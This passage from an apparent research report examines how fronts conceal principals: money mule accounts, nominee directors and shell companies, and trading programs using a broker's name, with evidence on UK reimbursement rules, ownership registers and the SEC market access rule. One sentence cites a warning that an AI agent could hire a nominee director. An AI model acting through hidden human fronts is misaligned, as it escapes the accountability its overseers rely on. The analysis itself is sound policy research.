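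Recruiters can evidently work on an industrial scale. But criminals use up accounts quickly, since each is at risk once a victim complains, and they have to keep finding new ones. Mule accounts now seem to be a running expense for criminals more than a fixed limit on what they can do, though banks can still raise that expense.

### What instant payments changed

Florêncio and Herley's argument also relied on banks having time to reverse transfers. They list five thefts from American businesses and a charity, totalling about $5 million, of which the banks blocked or reversed about 80%. Recovery in Britain is much lower. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned, found that banks recovered 16% of the value of scam claims that qualified for reimbursement, and at least some of the money in 28% of claims.

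The American and British cases differ in more than speed. The American cases were hacks that one journalist chose to report, whereas a British victim who has been tricked into paying may take months to realise it. But Faster Payments, which began in 2008, removed most of the delay that had helped banks. On the Lloyds figures, more than half the money is gone within an hour of arriving.

Banks responded partly with Confirmation of Payee, a service that compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering around 90% of payments, yet consumers still lost £460 million to push payment scams in 2023. We do not know how much they would have lost without the check. It is weak against mules because a mule's account has a real owner. A criminal can give the victim the mule's name, perhaps saying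 it belongs to an employee who handles payments, and the names will then match.

Another response is to hold suspicious payments. Frontier Economics describes one firm that added a system for holding and releasing higher-risk payments as part of a wider programme, after which its losses were about half its forecast. Specialist staff at some banks also phone customers to talk them out of a scam, which the banks call "breaking the spell". A hold gives staff back the chance to stop and ask questions, as a shop assistant can during a sale, but only if the payment has first been flagged.

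Criminals can also move to routes with fewer checks. Experts who spoke to Westmore and Owen expected more mules to spend money by card as banks tightened their controls on transfers.

### Finding mule accounts

Checks on new customers miss many mules. In the Lloyds data, about 60% of mule accounts were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five years old. Their owners probably opened many of them for ordinary use, long before anyone recruited them as mules. Mule accounts can also belong to companies, whose recorded directors may themselves be fronts.

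Banks therefore look for changes in how customers use their accounts. Credit Connect's *Money mule numbers surge among over-40s* describes a team at Lloyds that scans payments for these changes. An account that normally receives a salary and pays for groceries might suddenly receive several payments from strangers and be emptied within minutes. In India, an arm of the central bank has built a machine-learning tool called MuleHunter.AI to look for such patterns.

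Scams make up a tiny share of payments, which is a problem for all such tools. People and businesses in Britain made 5.09 billion Faster Payments in 2024, and Frontier Economics estimates that about 35,000 a month were scams after October that year. That is roughly one payment in 12,000. If a bank's software caught every scam and wrongly flagged only one honest payment in a thousand, it would still flag about twelve honest payments for each scam. An alert can justify a short hold or a phone call, but on its own it is a poor reason to close an account.

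A single bank also sees only part of the chain. A second-generation mule's bank sees money arrive from another customer's account, and the original victim has no reason to complain to that bank. To follow the money, banks have to combine their records, preferably while the money is still moving. Of the firms that Frontier Economics studied, fewer had taken steps against onward transfers than against sending or receiving scam payments. Data sharing becomes useful only once most firms take part, but small firms may pay more than they gain, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled. The low recovery rate suggests that banks seldom trace the money in time to recover it.

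Some firms are much weaker than others at stopping fraudulent payments. Westmore and Owen cite figures from the regulator showing that smaller payment firms accounted for just over 8% of Faster Payments in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. In the Lloyds data, one digital firm received 20% of the money that mules sent on through Faster Payments. As with gun dealers, a regulator can do a lot by concentrating on a few firms.

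### What the counts measure

British counts of money mules show different trends. The 226,957 closures that Insurance Edge reports were 23% more than in the previous year. But according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*, filings with Cifas, an organisation through which British firms share fraud records, fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, largely because of fewer cases among people under 30.

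Mule cases rose sharply a year later. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) counts more than 13,000 in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. People under 30 made up 57% of them. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of the rise to better detection and to a new filing category for mules that Cifas introduced in 2025.

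Whether cases rose also depends on which period is used for comparison. A 69% increase to 13,000 cases in the first half of 2026 implies about 7,700 in the first half of 2025. Cifas reports over 22,000 cases in the new category for all of 2025. If both figures count the same kind of case, the second half of 2025 had more than 14,000, slightly more than the first half of 2026.

These numbers show how many mules the banks found and reported. They can rise because there are more mules or because banks are looking harder, and a bank that ignored its mules would report very few. Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinates regular operations against mules and announces how many people police have identified and arrested, but those totals have the same weakness. The mule is also the easiest person in the chain to find, because the account is in their name. Westmore and Owen cite an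 estimate by Britain's National Crime Agency that criminals commit over 75% of reported fraud at least partly from overseas, so an arrest in Britain may get police no closer to the principal. The amount of money victims lose and the firms that receive it are better measures of whether a remedy works.

### Making the receiving bank pay

Until recently, the bank that held a mule's account had little to lose from a scam, because the victim's bank generally paid any reimbursement. Many large British banks had signed a voluntary code on reimbursing victims, and in 2023 they returned 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at most other firms. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of domestic push payment scams, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half.

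The maximum reimbursement is £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm can deduct up to £100. Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The rule is close to strict liability because the victim doesn't have to show that either bank did anything wrong, whether intentionally or through carelessness.

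Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023 and found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. The scam money firms received, relative to their total payments, fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms where it had been highest, and by at most 23% at the five where it had been lowest, some of which had no fall. The firms that faced the largest new bills therefore improved the most. Several firms said in interviews that the rule had led them to invest, and one that already reimbursed its customers said it would not otherwise have made major changes to its mule controls at that time.

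The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no control group. Unusually high or low rates also tend to move back towards the average by chance. This may have happened with outgoing payments, where changes at the five firms with the lowest rates ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. But chance alone is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five of the worst receiving firms. The rule probably reduced scams, though nobody can say by exactly how much. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) is too confident in its announcement that losses fell by £73 million "due to the policy", while Frontier Economics says it cannot be definitive about the size of the effect.

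Some of the fraud seems to have moved. Losses to international push payment scams had been stable for several years, but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing since before the rule. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs firms £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused all of the growth in international scams, and scams that take longer to report fell as much as the rest, the net effect would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule is worthwhile because scams would probably have grown without it.

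Victims are clearly better off, because the share of all scam losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. PSR (2026) reports 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, but excludes claims that the firms judged ineligible.

The rule could also have encouraged customers to claim refunds for scams that never happened, like the customer in Florêncio and Herley's argument who moves her own money and reports a theft. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false, though some suspect more false claims than they can prove. There is also no evidence that customers became careless, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed.

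### Punishing mules and closing accounts

While the British rule shifts costs between banks, Singapore has made it easier to convict the mule. In 2023 its Parliament created offences of rash and negligent money laundering. People act rashly if they have suspicions about a transaction but go ahead without further inquiries, and negligently if they go ahead despite warning signs that an ordinary, reasonable person would notice. Prosecutors can therefore convict a mule who chose not to ask questions, even if they cannot prove that the mule knew where the money came from.

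This deals directly with mules who know what they are doing and might otherwise escape by claiming ignorance. It should deter people less if they don't know that lending an account can be a crime, and the British poll suggests that many young people don't. A negligence offence can also punish the people who are easiest for recruiters to fool. The remedy therefore needs publicity too. Former mules told Jeffreson and colleagues that campaigns should stress practical consequences, such as losing a bank account or being unable to get a mortgage, because the criminality can seem abstract.

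British police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that they classify mules aged 17 and under as victims of financial exploitation. Police can also warn people with limited involvement by issuing "cease and desist" notices, which the officers considered effective. As with ATF's warnings to straw buyers, nobody has compared mules who received a notice with similar mules who did not. The comparison would need care, since 36% of the occasions in the survey were one-off events, and many mules would have stopped without a notice.

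A bank can punish a mule without going to court by closing the account and placing a fraud marker against the customer's name, which other firms can see. In interviews, unwitting mules said that closures and markers had made it harder to get jobs and housing. Professionals said that some mules are reluctant to seek help because they fear losing their accounts.

These people had at least moved criminal money. Others may lose their accounts because they received an unusual but honest payment. The British closure figures count everyone a bank identified as a mule, so they include any mistakes. Frontier Economics lists greater difficulty in getting banking services among the costs of the reimbursement rule but could not put a value on it. The rule gives a receiving bank a reason to be overcautious, because the bank pays half of the loss if it keeps a mule but bears little of the harm if it turns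 away an honest customer.

Closing an account without explanation also wastes a chance to warn its owner. Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed a former mule whose bank closed an account without giving a reason. The former mule searched online for one, without success, and eventually learned from a financial adviser what money muling was.

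## How do nominee directors and shell companies hide owners, and what has exposed them?

Criminals can also move money through a bank account in a company's name. The bank then knows the company and whoever signed for it, but may not know the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. The company is often a shell, which has no real business but has a legal identity, so it can own a house, sign a contract or hold money. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, quote a seller who described a company as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy".

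A large majority of shell companies serve legitimate purposes, such as holding assets, but a significant minority are central to crime, according to Findley, Nielson and Sharman in *Global Shell Games*. In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok uncovered North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company.

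The World Bank's study *The Puppet Masters* (2011), which Sharman co-wrote, examined 213 large corruption cases. In 150 of them, at least one company, trust or similar body helped hide who owned the money. Those 150 cases involved about $56 billion in total. The study covers only schemes that had come to light, so it cannot show how often such structures succeed.

### One structure, layer by layer

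Suppose an official who awards road contracts wants to collect bribes without her name becoming public. She first goes to a formation agent, a firm that sets up companies for clients, files the papers and pays the government's fee. A company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and can be ready within hours or days. An investigator who looks it up finds a name, a date and an address, often the agent's own. With a court order, the investigator can get a copy of the official's passport, but only if the agent asked her for one. One provider told researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

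The agent can also supply a nominee director, who is listed in the company registry and signs on the company's behalf. An investigator can question this person, but they may be a director of hundreds of companies and know little about this one. A nominee shareholder hides ownership in the same way, so an investigator who suspects the director is a front and asks who owns the shares gets another nominee's name instead of the owner's.

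On paper, two strangers now own and run the official's company, so she protects herself with a private side agreement. The nominee shareholder signs a declaration that the shares are really hers. The nominee director signs a power of attorney that lets her act for the company, and sometimes an undated letter of resignation. Nobody files these papers with the registry, but they are the best evidence against her, and investigators can get them through a search, a leak or a nominee who cooperates.

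Next, the company needs a bank account, and the bank has to ask who the beneficial owner is. The official can tell the truth and rely on the bank's confidentiality, or the nominee shareholder can pretend to be the owner. With a court order, an investigator can read the bank's forms and follow the payments. If the forms are false, the payments matter more, because the official will eventually want to spend the money.

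Finally, she replaces the nominee shareholder with a second company in another country. The investigator has to ask that country's authorities for help, and the second company may have nominees of its own.

Nominees charge more when they sense danger. One American provider told a customer who looked like a possible financier of terrorism that a working Florida company would need a local person to lend their name and open bank accounts. The provider would not consider doing that for less than $5,000 a month.

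### Researchers posing as customers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure the authorities can find out who owns a company. Findley and colleagues tested whether formation agents collect the information needed to identify owners. Through web searches, they found 3,773 providers in 182 countries, 1,785 of them in the United States, and sent them 7,466 emails from 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, mentioned tax, liability and confidentiality, and in most versions of the email asked what identity documents the provider would need. The researchers never bought a company.

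They assigned different versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In a second version, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, the consultant was a citizen of a country people associate with terrorism, such as Yemen, and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rules, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

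A provider complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID, and partly if it asked for weaker proof. Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would need to approach before one offered a company without any identity check, so a higher count means that anonymous companies are harder to get.

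The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. (Their 2022 paper gives a figure of around 10 for rich countries, which leaves the order unchanged.) Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas were among the best performers, and Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States were near the bottom. Among American providers that replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, the states whose providers are most likely to sell to foreigners, did especially badly.

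Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to compliance, since poor countries did better than rich ones. A more likely explanation is that rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their laws while neglecting their own providers. Findley and colleagues compared the results with a separate index of each country's laws in 2010 and found that stricter laws went with better compliance. They call the relationship relatively strong, but differences in the index accounted for only 17% of the variation in compliance. The United States was the biggest outlier, with far worse compliance than its laws would suggest.

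Providers also paid little attention to corruption risk, although the rules call for extra scrutiny of customers who look corrupt. The baseline customer needed 11.5 approaches on average, and the corrupt-looking customer needed 11.3. Among providers that replied, 34% demanded certified documents from the baseline customer and 33% from the corrupt-looking one. Findley and colleagues say that providers who answered the corrupt-looking customer were less likely to demand these documents, but their table gives little support for this. Such demands fell from 18.9% to 15.2% of all emails, mainly because fewer providers replied.

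The possible terrorist financer had more trouble and needed 18.5 approaches on average. This was partly because 58% of providers did not reply to him, compared with 45% for the baseline customer. But most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers wrote again to providers that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business, over 90% ignored that email too.

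Telling providers about the international rules made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, reduced offers of anonymous companies from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails, again largely because fewer providers replied. When customers offered extra money, demands for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2% of emails. Offers that required no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though this second change could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that providers are careless than that customers can bribe them.

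### Ten years later, and at the banks

The group repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches. Many countries had tightened their laws over the intervening ten years, but the results showed no visible improvement overall. Offers without any identity check rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals changed for the better, rising from 10.5% to 14.5%. Findley and colleagues warn that the two rounds drew on different pools of providers and that the differences may be too small to mean much.

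An anonymous company is much less useful without a bank account, so banks might catch what formation agents miss. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and used them to ask for accounts at all of the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others were innocuous. The banks offered accounts and properly identified owners at nearly the same rates for both groups. Larger sums of money did not sway them either.

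This makes greed a poor explanation. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines. A nominee with a genuine passport and a completed form meets all the requirements of such a routine.

### Licensing agents and regulating nominees

Findley and colleagues argue that the practical remedy is to license formation agents, require them to collect proof of identity, and audit them. Several countries that regulate agents had near-perfect records in the experiment. Some of those records may be partly luck, because the ranking included countries with as few as 25 approaches. A country whose providers broke the rules at the average international rate of 8.4% would have about an 11% chance of a clean record in 25 approaches. The result for tax havens as a group is harder to attribute to luck because it covers about 500 providers.

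The experiment measured what agents asked for, and no customer sent a false document or someone else's passport. Asking every customer for a passport will stop lazy criminals and leave a trail to careless ones, but a criminal who recruits a stand-in can still satisfy the agent. Licensing is still worth having, because agents then have a licence to lose and investigators have a file to request.

British law already requires every director, including nominees, to exercise independent judgement. But a director owes this duty to the company, and the person who secretly controls the company is very unlikely to sue. A liquidator or the state can act, though usually after the harm is done.

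Since 2022 the FATF's standard has let countries deal with nominees by making them disclose whom they act for, licensing them, or banning the practice. Singapore combines disclosure with licensing. Since June 2025, nobody there may serve as a nominee director by way of business unless a registered provider arranges the appointment and judges the person fit. Such rules work best on professionals, who have a business to protect. A cousin or a driver who lends a name as a favour will not register as a nominee, and a ban would also be hard to enforce against him. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, warns in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that an AI agent could hire a nominee too.

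### Registers and identity checks

A register of beneficial owners would spare investigators from going through each layer. At the time of the first experiment, Findley and colleagues knew of only one company registry, Jersey's, that held this information. Britain opened a public register in 2016, but for years its registry, Companies House, recorded whatever companies sent it. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr XXXXXX and for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

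Joke entries are a poor guide to a register's error rate because they are the easiest errors to find. When a nominee falsely declares himself the owner, the entry looks exactly like an honest one. Measuring that kind of error would require investigating who really controls a random sample of companies, which is the expensive work the register was meant to make unnecessary.

Since November 2025, Britain has required new company directors and newly declared owners to prove who they are, either to Companies House or through an authorised agent. Existing directors and owners had a year to do the same. The checks should remove invented people from the register and make it harder to use a stranger's name without permission. But a nominee can still pass with his own passport, just as a straw buyer can pass a background check.

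The check is still of some use against nominees. Once each verified person has a single identity across the register, officials can see who is listed as the director or owner of an implausible number of companies. They can also find the nominee and question him, which they could not do with Mr XXXXXX.

### Who bought the house?

Property is a better test of ownership reporting because researchers can count purchases before and after a rule begins. Hundtofte and Rantala (2018) explain in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets* that a person can hold a million dollars secretly in the United States by buying a house through a shell company without a mortgage. No bank has to examine the buyer, and the public record names only the company. Collin, Mishra and Økland (2024) found in *The Mystery of Anonymous Investment in US Real Estate* that companies that conceal their true owners held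 a considerable amount of property in New York, Miami and Boston.

In January 2016 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, announced Geographic Targeting Orders for Manhattan and Miami-Dade County. The orders required title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in the seller's ownership, to identify the beneficial owners of shell companies behind certain home purchases (ProMarket, 2018). FinCEN later extended the orders to more counties.

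Hundtofte and Rantala found that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70% after the orders, which would mean that most of these buyers had wanted anonymity. But Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of US property*, found no overall effect and little sign that buyers had switched to other kinds of purchase.

Both teams used data from the property website Zillow, but they covered different periods and places. Hundtofte and Rantala studied the response to the early orders. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi followed millions of sales from 2014 to 2019, and Brookings, an American think tank, says their study covered the 22 counties where the orders applied. Their staggered difference-in-differences design compared the change in each county when its orders began with the change over the same period in places without orders.

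The orders may have frightened buyers at first, then lost their effect when nothing happened to those who ignored them. The three researchers blame the lack of visible enforcement and of any check on the names buyers gave. Alternatively, the luxury markets in the first few counties may already have been cooling for other reasons. In a study of a few markets, such a slump can look like an effect of the orders. This error is less likely with the staggered design because the orders reached different counties at different times.

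The later result is more credible because the first orders did not cover purchases made entirely by wire transfer, a gap that FinCEN closed only in 2017. A buyer who wanted to stay anonymous could have paid by wire instead of giving up the house, so the orders alone are unlikely to have deterred 70% of purchases.

British evidence is more encouraging. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Britain required overseas companies that owned property there to name their beneficial owners in a public register. In *The End of Londongrad?*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) found that new property purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to those by companies from elsewhere. They consider this consistent with transparency making illicit investment more costly.

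Unlike the American orders, the British rule let anyone read the register, required a regulated British firm to verify the information, and prevented a company that failed to register from being recorded as the owner of newly bought property. These measures were introduced together, so the study cannot show which mattered most. The last is probably important, because buyers cannot get what they want until they comply. Some buyers may also have switched to British companies or individual nominees, which a fall in purchases from tax havens would not reveal.

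Brookings reports that new registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had favoured, fell by more than 70% when the partnerships had to report their owners. Many users evidently disliked disclosure, but here too the success may be only apparent, because criminals can often switch to another kind of legal entity.

### Privacy and the retreat from ownership reporting

Registers also expose people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule requiring member states to open their beneficial ownership registers to the general public. The case came from Luxembourg, where a company and an individual had objected to the publication of owners' details. The court held that giving everyone access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and that governments had not shown the interference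 to be strictly necessary. Countries including Luxembourg and the Netherlands promptly closed their registers to the public.

The ruling did not affect access for the police and other authorities. The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information, and a 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to provide this access. This is a reasonable compromise if approval is quick and covers broad searches. Reporters often discover a nominee by noticing the same name behind many companies, which they cannot do if they must justify each request. Knobel blames the misuse of privacy arguments for how few public registers were left in 2025. He campaigns for open registers, but the Milwaukee gun shop's behaviour after the press lost access to the trace data suggested that outside scrutiny does have value of its own.

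The United States has gone much further and stopped collecting most of the information. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the history in *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021, and from January 2024 it required tens of millions of companies to report their owners to FinCEN, which kept the reports in a database closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against domestic companies and then exempted them. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they don't have to name American owners.

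The courts did not force this change. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. On 27 October 2026, 21 attorneys general sued to overturn the exemption. The Illinois Attorney General, one of the plaintiffs, says in *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) that the exemption frees 99.9% of businesses from the Act. Whatever the exact figure, the exemption plainly covers almost every company that an American formation agent would sell.

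Banks must still identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts, but since February 2026 they have had to do so only when a company first opens an account, when they learn something that casts doubt on earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. A company could open an account under its real owner and later change hands without the bank asking again. The group's experiment also gives little reason to expect banks to examine risky companies closely when they open accounts.

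FinCEN has announced that it will delete the information Americans have already reported, and the attorneys general say it plans to finish by February 2027. If they win after that date, the duty to report could return, but companies would have to file again. Investigators would also have lost the record of who claimed to own each company before the exemption, which could have helped them spot a nominee who appeared later.

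## What happened when trading programs worked under a broker's name?

In the American stock market of the late 2000s, trading firms' software could send more than a thousand orders a second under a broker's name, and some brokers checked none of them before they reached the exchange. This is the closest precedent for concealed principals acting through software at high speed, although most firms probably cared more about speed than secrecy.

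Only a registered broker-dealer, a firm licensed to trade securities for itself or for customers, can be a member of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund that is not a member needs a broker, which can let the fund send orders under the broker's market participant identifier, the code that identifies which member an order comes from. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, describes two versions of this arrangement in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's systems before reaching the exchange, while with sponsored access they bypass those systems.

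Sponsored access was "naked" when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The exchange saw only the broker's identifier. The broker knew who its customer was but might not know what the customer was doing. Brokers were supposed to be gatekeepers as well as fronts, but some accepted customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

Customers wanted sponsored access for ordinary commercial reasons. Skipping the broker's checks saved microseconds, which matter to a firm competing to trade first. Sponsored access could also reduce fees and help keep a trading strategy confidential.

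In December 2009 the consultancy Aite Group estimated that firms with naked access did 38% of all US stock trading, up from 9% in 2005, according to a Reuters report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). Aite estimated that sponsored access of all kinds made up half of trading volume. According to elEconomista, which carried the Reuters story, these figures came from trading venues, brokers, vendors and trading firms, along with Aite's own estimates, so they are approximate. An exchange could not easily have produced a better count, because orders carried the broker's identifier whether or not anyone had checked them.

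### The market access rule

Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers. But holding them responsible afterwards helps little when a program can do enormous damage before anyone notices. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If staff take two minutes to spot the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

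In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, and brokers had to comply by July 2011. The rule covers every broker-dealer with access to an exchange, whether it trades for customers or for itself. It also covers alternative trading systems, which match buyers and sellers without being exchanges. Some of these systems accepted orders directly from firms that were not brokers, so the SEC made the broker that ran the system responsible for checking those orders. Several firms argued that exchanges should do some of the checking instead. The SEC let exchanges add their own checks but kept the main duty on brokers.

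Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's software must reject it if it would put the customer over the credit limit the broker has set for them. The limit covers orders sent as well as completed trades, because a fast program can run up a large exposure before its trades go through. A broker can split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it cannot then move an unused amount from one exchange to another.

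The software must also catch likely mistakes, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2, and orders that look like accidental duplicates. It must block orders that would break rules, such as those on trading halts, and orders for securities the customer is not allowed to trade. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the system. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade. The SEC expects them to be able to identify the customer behind the trade, though they can check for manipulation later.

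The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control of these checks. It can buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may change the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the checks would be policing itself. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

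The one exception applies when a broker's customer is another registered broker with customers of its own. Because the first broker may see only their combined trades, it can agree in a written contract to let the second broker run checks that require knowledge of those customers, including surveillance for manipulation. The first broker remains responsible for the whole system, so the exchange always has one member to hold to account.

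### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large broker whose own software failed on 1 August 2012. No one was using Knight as a front that day, but the case is relevant because it tested whether a broker's checks could stop a program that was acting too fast for staff to keep up.

Knight used an automated router to split each customer order into smaller ones and send them to the market. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that a technician updating the router failed to copy the new code to one server, and nobody else checked the work. The old code on that server had once included a feature that stopped it from sending more small orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the code.

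The router was handling 212 small orders from retail customers. The SEC found that over 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought a net $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of the other 74, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost over $460 million on these positions.

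Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, according to Advisor.ca. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC brought its first case under the market access rule against Knight, charging that the firm lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market. Comparing the shares leaving the router with those customers had ordered would have exposed the fault almost at once, and a limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the router even if nobody understood the cause. Knight had reviewed its controls, but Compliance Week reports that the firm mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering how the router might malfunction.

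Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was under 3% of what the error had cost the firm. A broker therefore has a strong reason to prevent this kind of accident even without a penalty, but much less reason to stop a customer who cheats other investors while paying the broker commission on every trade.

### Lek Securities and Avalon

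Avalon FA, a trading firm based in Kiev, reached US markets through Lek Securities, a New York broker. The SEC sued both in March 2017. According to Hamilton's *SEC Charges Lek Securities*, the agency alleged that Avalon advertised itself to traders as a place to engage in layering, a form of market manipulation. The agency also alleged that Avalon had manipulated US markets hundreds of thousands of times and made more than $21 million from layering over five years.

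In layering, a trader places a genuine order to sell a stock alongside several orders to buy it that he intends to cancel. The false buy orders make demand look stronger and push the price up. After selling his shares at the higher price, he cancels the false orders. He can then do the same in reverse to buy shares cheaply.

Each of these orders can pass the checks for price, size and credit, because the manipulation lies in the pattern of orders and the intention to cancel. A broker has to study a customer's orders together to detect it. Lek had controls against layering, but the SEC alleged that it relaxed them for Avalon and improved the technology Avalon used, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Prevails in Manipulation Case*. Sergey Pustelnik, one of Avalon's two principals, had also worked for Lek. Exclusive control by the broker is a weak safeguard if the broker's own staff want the trades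 to go through.

The arrangement also involved more intermediaries than ordinary sponsored access. The traders acted through Avalon, which acted through Lek, and an exchange would have seen only Lek. The SEC sued the two firms, Lek's chief executive and Avalon's two principals, but not the individual traders.

Lek Securities and its chief executive settled shortly before the trial in 2019 and admitted that the trading had occurred and was manipulative, according to the SEC. A jury then found Avalon and its two principals liable. The court ordered each to pay a $7.5 million penalty, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2022 (SEC, 2022). The penalties total $22.5 million, barely more than the alleged profits. On its own, a penalty of that size would deter only a firm almost certain to be caught and made to pay.

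### Identifying the trader

The market access rule makes the broker answerable but does not identify the customer to the exchange. Regulators have other ways to find out who the customer is. For decades they sent brokers paper questionnaires called "blue sheets", which they replaced with an electronic system in the late 1980s. A broker's reply gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, among other details.

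Since then the SEC has also given large traders their own identifiers. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC for a number and give it to each of their brokers. But as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains, the blue sheet system covers only completed trades. It leaves out the cancelled orders that investigators need to prove layering.

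The SEC required the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012 to fill this gap, and the exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024. Exchanges and brokers report each step of an order, from the customer's instruction through any routing and changes to its execution or cancellation. The system links these steps under a single order number.

The audit trail also gives each customer an anonymous number. The broker's software converts the customer's social security number into a code, and a separate part of the audit trail converts that code into the final number, which the broker never sees. The same person gets the same number at every broker, so regulators can detect someone who places genuine orders through one broker and false ones through another.

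The anonymous number still depends on what the broker knows. The rules define a customer as the account holder and anyone else whose instructions the broker is authorised to accept, so a person who secretly directs the account holder does not appear. If many traders share one login, their orders may appear to come from the same customer.

The original plan was for the audit trail to hold customers' personal details too, but the SEC has gradually abandoned it. In 2020 it let brokers stop reporting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of individuals with American social security or taxpayer numbers. The agency feared that hackers could use these details to impersonate customers and access their accounts, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025).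 The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) extended this exemption to companies and foreign individuals in January 2026, and required the system's operator to delete the details it already held.

A regulator who wants a name now has to find out which broker reported the account and ask that broker. The SEC considers this relatively efficient, and with an honest broker the main drawback is probably delay. With a broker like Lek, the request could warn the people under investigation. The 2026 change removed the names of foreign firms such as Avalon, so it matters more for catching fronts than the 2025 change did.

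The audit trail has also been expensive. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the exchanges initially approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. One reason is the growth in automated trading. The original plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Cost cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

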